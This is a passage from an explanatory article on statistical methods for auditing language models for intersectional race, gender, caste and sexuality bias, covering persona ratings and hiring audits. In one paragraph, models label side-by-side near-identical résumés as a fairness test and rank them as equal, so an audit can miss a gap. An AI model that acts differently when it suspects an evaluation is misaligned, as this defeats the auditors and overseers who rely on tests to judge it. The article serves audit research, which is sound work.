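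An ordinary regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients. MAIHDA needs 13 and a variance, because it treats the 384 interactions as draws from one distribution. It then estimates each one by shrinking the observed departure towards zero. The share it keeps is

σ²u / (σ²u + σ²e/n),

where n is the number of people in the stratum. With the variances above, a stratum of 10 people keeps 8% of its departure, one of 100 keeps 47%, and one of 1,000 keeps 90%. If each averaged 5 points above its additive prediction, the estimated interactions would be 0.4, 2.3 and 4.5 points. Small strata often look extreme by chance, and shrinkage guards against taking them at face value. It also hides real interactions in small groups, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

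For yes-or-no outcomes, the logistic version of the method adds u to the log-odds, and the auditor can convert the interaction to a probability by subtracting the additive prediction from the full one. For diabetes in the same simulated data, the additive share is 92.2%, close to the linear result.

MAIHDA and an ordinary interaction regression can disagree on the same data. Evans (2019) found this for seven health outcomes in *Adding interactions to models of intersectional health inequalities*. One reason is that the ordinary regression measures the interaction against a reference group, while MAIHDA measures it against average effects and then shrinks the estimate. Some sociologists prefer the ordinary version. Evans, Borrell and Bell (2024) reply to one such critique in *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach*.

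Researchers usually flag a cell when the 95% interval around its u excludes zero. Shrinkage makes false positives rarer, but this check doesn't limit the chance of getting at least one among hundreds of cells. In a German study of reading scores that Leckie and colleagues describe, six of 40 strata differed from their additive predictions by ten points or more, and only one departure was significant. An auditor who uses MAIHDA on 738 cells has to decide separately how many false flags to tolerate.

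### Rounded answers

The simulated ratings so far were continuous, but real ones are whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a persona with a hidden score of 2.2 on an item where answers change from 2 to 3 at 2.5. Two attributes each add 0.2 to the score. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but together they give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answers therefore show an interaction even though the attributes' effects on the hidden score are additive. A 50% threshold similarly created interactions in the loan decisions.

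The researchers rounded 150 additive datasets to the questionnaires' answer categories and repeated the comparison with larger planted interactions, of two standard deviations. The comparison includes PERMANOVA, a permutation test that covers a whole pair of attributes and can't identify the cell responsible.

| Method | False flag, continuous item ratings | False flag, rounded item ratings | Recall, rounded | Precision, rounded |
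| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addis | 4.7% | 20.0% | 78.1% | 0.72 |
| Item regressions, robust errors | 3.3% | 99.3% | 58.8% | 0.20 |
| Item regressions, classical errors | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 0.20 |
| MAIHDA | not tested | 96.7% | 76.0% | 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | not tested | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.02 |

Robust standard errors fix the item regressions on continuous ratings but not on rounded ones, because they correct for unequal noise and rounding changes the averages themselves. With rounded data, almost every cell departs slightly from its additive prediction, and a sensitive test on thousands of combinations will detect some of these departures. MAIHDA's 96.7% is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The researchers ran it on only 30 datasets, all of them rounded, so its error rate on truly additive data is unknown.

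The 20% rate for Addis is four times its target, and it depends on a scoring decision. In a typical rounded dataset, rounding alone creates interactions in about three cells that are strong enough for the test to be likely to detect. The researchers did not count flags in those cells as errors; counting them would raise the rate to 40%. They report both figures because their preregistered analysis plan said that every flag on such data would count as false. On simulated data that copied the full audit, the rate under the more lenient scoring ranged from 7.5% to 56%.

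A further check suggests that the test works. The researchers kept the uneven noise of the rounded answers but made the averages exactly additive, and the rate fell to 4.7%. Addis is therefore detecting real interactions on the answer scale. Whether these count as bias depends on what the auditor wants to measure. If another program reads the answers, a 3 instead of a 2 has consequences whatever caused it. If the answers are only a proxy for the model's underlying rating of a person, the difference is an artefact of the questionnaire.

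### Where the models' answers depart from addition

On the real ratings, Addis flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells (3.0%) per open model using trait scores. The common rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%), and the two methods flagged only about nine of the same cells. Using individual items instead of trait scores, Addis flagged 55 cells (7.5%), so the measured amount of intersectional bias in a model depends on how the auditor summarises its answers.

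The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation stands out in every model. Its 12 cells make up less than 2% of the tested cells but a third of the flags on trait scores. The interaction appears for queer transgender and heterosexual transgender personas in all 13 open models, and for queer men in 12. All three interactions appear in DeepSeek. Models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted, more agreeable and less anxious than their two labels predict. Heterosexual transgender personas and queer men shifted the opposite way, towards more anxiety and less extraversion. The shifts are small on any one trait. A typical model scored queer transgender personas 0.28 points lower than predicted on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21.

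The three findings are not independent. Suppose a model treats all 12 combinations alike, except that it gives queer transgender personas 12 extra points. An additive regression spreads some of the excess over the averages for "transgender" and "queer", and leaves these average residuals:

| | Heterosexual | Gay | Lesbian | Queer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Woman | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
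| Transgender person | −2 | −2 | −2 | +6 |

A single unusual cell has produced departures in all 12 cells. The extraversion ratings show this pattern, since every significant departure among the 12 has the sign shown in the table. When Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender personas to the regression, queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models. Other cells in the transgender row remained significant, so this one combination does not explain every departure, but counting flagged cells overstates the number of separate biases.

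The block also contains combinations that few texts describe, such as a man whom the prompt calls a lesbian. The researchers kept these so that they could estimate every cell, but they warn that a flag in one of these cells may reflect the model's response to a contradiction. None of the three main combinations is of this kind, but these cells still count toward the averages for "man" and "lesbian" and so affect the additive predictions for the rest of the block.

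### Changing two labels in the same persona

No caste cell was significant in more than 4 of the 13 models. A caste-by-class cell contains only about 54 personas on average, compared with 833 for gender identity by orientation, so the test had little power. The researchers therefore tested one caste combination with matched prompts.

They wrote each persona in four versions that differ only in two labels. For caste and class, the versions are a rich Brahmin, a poor working-class Brahmin, a rich Dalit and a poor working-class Dalit. Brahmins rank highest in the traditional caste order, and Dalits are the communities it treated as "untouchable". The interaction is the ordinary b3, calculated from one persona's four ratings. Other details, such as scene, religion and age, are the same in all four versions, so their separate effects cancel.

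| First label | Second label | Size of interaction (median) | Models above the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man → transgender person | Heterosexual → queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man → woman | Heterosexual → queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin → Dalit | Rich → poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult → senior citizen | Middle → upper middle class | 0.47 | yardstick |

The last row changes two labels by one small step each. The researchers expected little interaction there, so it is a baseline for the other rows. The interaction in the first row is about five times as large, which confirms the main finding from the large audit. The second row shows that this finding is largely specific to the transgender label.

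The caste result is new and nearly as large. Models rated poor Dalits as more conscientious and less extraverted than the separate effects of caste and poverty predict. For depression, Llama 3 8B shifted the rating up by 0.31 standard deviations, while Ministral 14B shifted it down by 0.50. An auditor who relied only on the 738-cell search would have concluded that caste hardly interacts with other attributes.

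Conclusions from matched prompts depend on the rule used to interpret them. The bias-testing method HInter flags an item when changing both labels changes the answer but changing either one alone does not. The rounding example meets that condition even though its hidden scores contain no interaction. When Rahul and colleagues applied the rule to their matched prompts, it flagged all four comparisons in every model, including the yardstick. It also flagged nearly every item in simulated additive data. Calculating b3 from the four ratings avoids much of this problem, because a small shift in a few rounded answers changes the average only slightly.

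### What changed with the wording

The researchers rewrote every prompt twice, changing the scenes, the questions, the answer labels and the system prompt but keeping the identity labels. They tested the new versions with 3,000 personas on 12 models. At least two of four key combinations of gender identity and orientation still showed an interaction in 10 models under one rewording and in 8 under the other.

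The direction was much less stable. With the original wording, 7 of these 12 models rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than their labels predict. With one rewording 5 models did, and with the other 1 did. An auditor using only the original prompts could have reported that the two identities partly cancel each other's effect on anxiety, but that claim would not have held on the reworded prompts. In every open model, the largest effect of a scene on individual items was also larger than the largest effect of an identity value.

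Rahul and colleagues retested five models on a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, half the size of the first, and got similar results. The three main combinations were again significant at the item level in all five models, but only 52% of all flagged cells were significant again. Some of the others may be real interactions that the smaller sample could not detect. The researchers treat a single weak cell as a lead to follow up, and a pattern across a block of cells as a finding.

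When answers are rounded, they recommend confirming individual flags with an ordinal model, a relative of logistic regression that estimates the cut points between answers along with the effects. They did this for the three main combinations, and the direction of the anxiety shift stayed the same, so treating the answers as ordinary numbers does not explain it. Part of a flagged pair's effect may also come from a third attribute, since a large planted three-way interaction showed up in each of the pairs it contained.

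Varying the attributes independently makes the cells comparable but the population unrealistic, because caste, class and religion are closely linked in India. The percentages therefore describe how the models respond to combinations of labels. They don't measure harm or estimate how many people a biased system would affect. A lower anxiety rating might help a queer transgender person get a stressful job but delay their referral to a therapist, so an auditor has to consider which decision the rating informs when judging the direction of each interaction.

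## Hiring audits of closed models and what the coefficients can show

Most of the models in the Indian audit were open, so other researchers can rerun the same versions. An auditor of a commercial hiring tool usually sees only the prompts and the answers, and the company can change the model at any time. Three recent audits of hiring decisions show how much a regression can establish under these conditions. All three signal race and gender through applicants' names, but only one tests whether the two interact.

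### Three résumés and 13 chatbots

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight chatbot services through their free versions, as a hiring manager might use them. Some services offered both a fast and a slow model, so the study covered 13 models. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Webster wrote three fictitious résumés: a strong one for a finance director job, a middling one for an HR manager job and a weak one for a senior fraud prevention job. Each résumé appeared under 18 names, three for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Black, Hispanic and white). Each model scored every version from 1 to 100 in three rounds, so each model gave each résumé 54 scores.

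The test for interactions was a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which is a linear regression with dummies for race and gender and their products. Its F statistic compares the cells' departures from the additive prediction with the variation inside the cells. With three ethnic groups, the F test covers two interaction coefficients at once.

Of the 39 tests, one for each combination of model and résumé, five gave a significant interaction at the 5% level. Two of the five are invalid because Grok 3 gave the finance and HR résumés 92 points every time, whatever the name, which makes the F statistic zero divided by zero. That leaves three significant results in 37 usable tests, and chance alone would produce three or more about 28% of the time. Webster labels these tests exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

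All three remaining interactions came from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, two from Flash (the fast one) and one from Pro (the slow one). The table shows the HR résumé's average scores relative to the same résumé without a name.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −14.9 | −5.4 | −5.3 | −6.0 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.6 | +1.8 | −6.4 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

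Flash penalized white men and Pro penalized Black men, so their interaction coefficients have opposite signs. An employer could not rely on a test of one version to judge bias in the other.

Webster's main analysis of "intersectional bias" instead compares each of the six groups with the nameless résumé. Flash scored the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower with every kind of name than with no name. Most of that gap comes from adding any name, and the gap could exist even if the interaction were zero.

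Near-constant scores also inflate Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, because it divides the gap between groups by the standard deviation within them. Mistral's fast model scored the HR résumé 6.3 points lower for white men, and the standard deviation within groups was only about 0.9 points. Webster reports this gap as a Cohen's d of 6.9, where 0.8 counts as large. The gap in points is more useful.

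Every coefficient for Grok's finance and HR scores is zero, but this doesn't establish that Grok is fair. It also gave 92 points to a restaurant worker whose résumé mentioned overhearing finance executives at lunch. Webster therefore recommends checking that a tool can distinguish qualified from unqualified candidates before interpreting equal scores.

### 24,024 pairs without an interaction term

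Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger audit, using 6,006 American entry-level job postings and writing four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

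GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model tested, answered yes for applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the remaining 1,396, it favoured the white applicant in 953 and the other applicant in 443. The test assesses whether chance could plausibly produce a split this uneven. Conditional logistic regression, the version for matched pairs, gives a coefficient of ln(953/443) = 0.77, an odds ratio of 2.15.

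An ordinary logistic regression that ignored the pairing would give an odds ratio of about 1.3, since the overall rates were roughly 92% and 90%. The larger, paired odds ratio compares the odds for the same résumé and job, while the smaller one compares the odds across the whole pool. Odds ratios from matched and unmatched audits are therefore not comparable, even when the model and percentages are identical.

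In a second test, Gao and colleagues crossed race with gender, so each résumé appeared as a Black woman's, a Black man's, a white woman's and a white man's. They report the gender gap averaged over both races but do not report an interaction, although their data could be used to estimate one. An auditor could subtract the white gender gap from the Black gender gap in each set of four answers, then average the 24,024 differences. The published interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo's gender gap implies a standard error of about 0.11 points. The interaction's standard error would be about twice that, small enough to detect an interaction of roughly 0.6 points.

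The researchers report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women. That correlation is across models, whereas an interaction concerns applicants within one model. A model could favour both groups without any interaction between race and gender.

### Rating, ranking and position

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether question format changes the result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

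The audit sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage. It also used 40 names, five for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications.

None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to an effect in hiring was a rating advantage of 0.047 points for Black over white applicants, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The audit's twelve interactions are between group and format, and measure, for example, whether the Black-white gap is larger in ratings than in rankings. None differed significantly from zero. The design also crosses race with gender, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not test that interaction.

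In a ranking of four, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same regression was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference of 0.045 has an interval from −0.167 to +0.057, so the audit can't establish which effect is larger. The interval is lopsided because 0.049 is the largest of twelve noisy estimates, and taking the largest again in every resampled dataset exaggerates the demographic effect.

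Position did not distort the race estimates because each group appeared equally often in each position. Without that balance, it could have. For example, if an audit always listed white men first, their bonus of 0.11 places would enter the race-gender interaction in full, because the interaction adds or subtracts each race-gender group's average once.

The audit contains an example of this kind of mistake. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of the hiring test with a reworded instruction. Black names averaged 3.01 and white names 3.43, an apparent penalty that the original wording had not shown. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications paired with white names. The interaction between race and wording, estimated on the same applications, was −0.01.

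When applications differed only in a hobby or in the race suggested by the name, models ranked the candidates as equal every time. They described the request as a fairness test in 89% of these cases, compared with 2% when the applications varied in quality. An auditor who has a model rank near-identical résumés side by side may therefore find no gap because the model detected the similarity.

### Repeating a prompt is not new evidence

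Suppose an auditor tests one résumé under five women's names and five men's names and sends each of the ten prompts 100 times. The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It answers yes for three of the women's names and two of the men's, which gives 300 yeses out of 500 for women and 200 out of 500 for men.

The log odds ratio is ln(2.25) = 0.81. If the 1,000 answers were independent, its standard error would be

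√(1/300 + 1/200 + 1/200 + 1/300) = 0.129,

and the gap would be 6.3 standard errors from zero. But the auditor has only ten different answers, each copied 100 times. With 3 of 5 against 2 of 5, the log odds ratio is still 0.81, but the standard error is 1.29 and the gap is 0.6 standard errors from zero.

A real model's answers to the same prompt fall between identical and independent. The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures how alike answers to the same prompt are. In the example ρ is 1, so the design effect is 100 and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to ten independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, has 8,830 answers to 350 prompts with a ρ of 0.171. Its design effect is 5.15, so the answers are equivalent to about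 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals should be 2.3 times as wide.

The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each prompt and analyse the averages. Clustered standard errors do much the same within a regression by letting the errors in a group be correlated, without changing the coefficients. An auditor can cluster by two variables at once, as *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does with survey question and fictitious biography. A common minimum is about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 8% to 12% of the time.

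Choosing the cluster means working out which material repeats. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, rewrote 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas in eight versions each, one for every combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. They clustered by the original application. The hiring audits differ in this respect:

| Audit | What repeats | What the analysis treats as independent |
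| --- | --- | --- |
| Webster | 18 names, three rounds, one résumé per test | Every score |
| Gao and colleagues | 6,006 postings, four pairs each | Postings |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 applications, eight versions each | Original applications |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 applications under 40 names | Neither; random effects for both |

Names need more care than résumés. Every group gets the same résumés, so a résumé's peculiarities cancel when the auditor compares groups, but a name's peculiarities don't, because each name belongs to only one race-gender cell. If name effects within a cell have a standard deviation of τ and each cell has m names, the names alone give the interaction a standard error of 2τ/√m. With τ at 0.1 points and five names per cell, that is 0.09 points, however often the auditor repeats the prompts. Random effects for names add this uncertainty to the standard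 errors. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, τ was only 0.004 standard deviations, so the choice of names hardly mattered.

It could matter for Webster's results. With 54 independent scores, an interaction needs an F statistic of 3.19 to be significant. With 18 name averages it needs 3.89. Gemini's three interactions had F statistics of 4.02, 3.76 and 3.5, so only one would pass even if averaging left the statistics unchanged. (The paper prints 102 error degrees of freedom for these tests, which would take 108 scores, twice as many as the design produces.)

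### How many prompts an interaction needs

An audit has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 standard errors from zero. For yes-or-no answers to unrelated prompts, the number needed in each of the four cells is

n = 4p(1 − p) × (2.8/δ)²,

where p is the rate of "yes" answers and δ is the interaction, both as proportions.

| Interaction | Prompts per cell, "yes" rate near 50% | Prompts per cell, "yes" rate near 10% |
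| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 1,129 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 7,056 |
| 1 point | 78,400 | 28,224 |

A three-way interaction compares eight cells and needs twice as many prompts in each.

Using the same résumé in every cell reduces these numbers a great deal. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave different answers in only 908 of the 24,024 pairs. The standard error of its race gap was about 0.13 points, compared with 0.46 without the pairing, so an unmatched design would have needed about twelve times as many prompts for the same precision. Matching is especially effective for models that answer almost deterministically, because most of the variation in their answers comes from the résumé and the job.

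Even a matched audit can be too small to detect interactions. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the Black-white rating gap in hiring with a standard error of 0.023 points, enough to detect a gap of 0.064. By Gelman's factor of two, a race-gender interaction would have to reach about 0.13 points to be detectable, which is more than the 0.090-point race gap that the charitable-aid study reported. More names and more applications would lower that threshold, but repeating the same prompts at a temperature of zero, where the model always gives its most likely answer, would not.

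### What a name stands for

The coefficient on "Black" in a name-based audit measures the effect of a set of names, from which models may infer more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what the names in its hiring test suggested. All four recognised the intended race every time. One model also associated 93% of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while Qwen did so for none of them. No model associated any white-coded name with lower status. A race gap in the model with the 93% rate could therefore be partly a class gap, and isolating race would require names that differ in race but not in perceived status.

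Names also suggest age and familiarity. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested preferred popular names and names associated with women, older people and white people. If the Black women's names in an audit are from a younger generation than the white women's, some of the interaction may be an age effect.

Adding other cues to the résumé does not solve the problem. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, honorifics, pronouns, affiliations and gendered descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, to 2,484 résumés. Five models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The researchers then varied the descriptions separately from the names, honorifics and pronouns on 300 résumés. Where the names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted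 for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest. The title "Mrs." also signals marriage, although this affected the salary estimates of only one model.

The same audit found that models recognised a "white" version as white in only 8% of cases, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Many audits use white applicants as the reference group, but here the coefficient on "Black" would compare applicants whose race the model recognised with applicants whose race was unclear to it. Another audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), describes a test by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers.

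### What randomised labels establish

Because the names are assigned at random, the groups are equally qualified on average, so a gap between them is a causal effect of those names, in those prompts, on that version of the model. The effect can change with the setup. Four audits compared how GPT-3.5 treats men and women, possibly using different versions. The model gave women higher scores in the résumé audit by An and colleagues and in the teaching applications, but it favoured men in the yes-or-no decisions that Gao and colleagues collected and in the salary estimates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding details such as a company's culture to the prompt brought back race and gender gaps of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests.

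Gaebler and colleagues also point out that a correspondence experiment, which changes only the signals of identity, can miss discrimination. If a hiring tool deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the application, every coefficient will be zero, including the interaction. Yet when the researchers redacted the teaching applications in this way, models could still infer race and gender from the rest of the text, and the groups' selection rates hardly changed. A tool could penalise people through those remaining clues and still pass the audit. The experiment measures the effect of changing a name on an otherwise fixed application, not how a system treats real applicants, whose applications also differ between groups in other ways.

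An interaction coefficient doesn't show what caused it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's low scores for white men might reflect an overcorrection during training, a reaction to one of three first names, or an association between HR work and women, and the coefficient would be the same in each case. It also can't show whether the developer intended the gap, because a developer who never noticed it could have built the same model.

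Outputs from finished products can't provide the comparisons needed to show which part of training caused a bias. Gao and colleagues suggest that better alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, explains the reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and newer models. But only one of their models dates from 2023, and successive models also differ in size and in the text they learned from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of alignment. It found that alignment shifted models' internal representations of women and Black candidates towards higher hiring odds and those of disabled candidates towards lower odds.

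### Models that change during an audit

In 13 of Webster's 39 combinations of model and résumé, scores changed significantly over the three rounds. ChatGPT's slow model scored the finance résumé 7.7 points lower in the third round than in the first, a larger shift than most of the gaps between groups. Webster put the résumés in a new random order in each round, so the shifts affected every group about equally. If an auditor had tested one group at a time and scores had dropped during testing of the last of four groups, the entire drop would have appeared as an interaction.

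A model can change even when its version number stays fixed. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that providers can change how they run a model, such as its numerical precision or safety filters, without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) also distinguishes replacing a model from drift within a single labelled model. The audit by Gao and colleagues contains an unexplained jump in approval rates. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, while no other model's rate differed by more than nine points between the two. The provider's settings may have changed, but the applicant profiles also differed, and one of the figures could be a misprint.

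Setting the temperature to zero may not remove all randomness from a model's decisions. Gao and colleagues describe their decisions at this setting as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that two of the services they used added randomness they could not control.

Auditors can send prompts from different cells in random order, record the dates, and send a fixed set of prompts at both the start and end to check whether the model has changed. Change detectors make this last check more sensitive. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) finds prompts on the border between two answers, where a slight change in the model shifts the mix of answers, and then watches only those. Without such checks, an audit may describe a model that customers no longer use. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same concern about compliance documents.

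### What token probabilities and internals add

Suppose a model gives a "yes" the probabilities 70% for white men, 75% for white women, 75% for Black men and 60% for Black women. At a temperature of zero it answers yes to all four. The gaps in the decisions are zero, and a logistic regression has no finite estimates because no cell contains a "no". The probabilities show a strong interaction:

ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.75/0.25) + ln(0.7/0.3) = −0.94.

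An auditor who can read the token probabilities can therefore see gaps that have not yet changed a decision. The probabilities also help detect drift, and according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. However, only some services return them.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used such probabilities in a mortgage test with 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. They regressed both the decision and the log-odds of approval, which is the model's margin between approval and denial, on race, credit score and their products. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, showed no racial gap in either the decision or the log-odds.

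The researchers then looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. These differed between Black and white names, and the difference grew through most layers. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations in a middle layer reversed nearly all the affected decisions. Pushing white applicants towards the Black average changed many decisions, while pushing Black applicants towards the white average changed few. In Qwen2.5, another open model, pushing Black applicants towards the white average had the larger effect.

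A regression on the outputs could not have found any of this. The experiment shows that information about race remained available to Gemma and could affect its decisions under other conditions. It doesn't show that Gemma treated any applicant unfairly, because the multiples went up to 40 and this intervention doesn't occur in ordinary use. The researchers created some of those other conditions by letting a second model rewrite the prompt until Gemma disadvantaged Black applicants, and by retraining fewer than 6,000 of Gemma's parameters. The hiring test in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* gave a similar result. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but changing the models' internal measure of expertise altered whom they hired.

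*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends audits based on outputs alone as the minimum regulators should require. Such audits work for any kind of model and test the system as customers use it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have the weights and activations, as well as the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results. Those records could contain evidence about the source of a gap and what the developer knew. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since readers need this to interpret the result.
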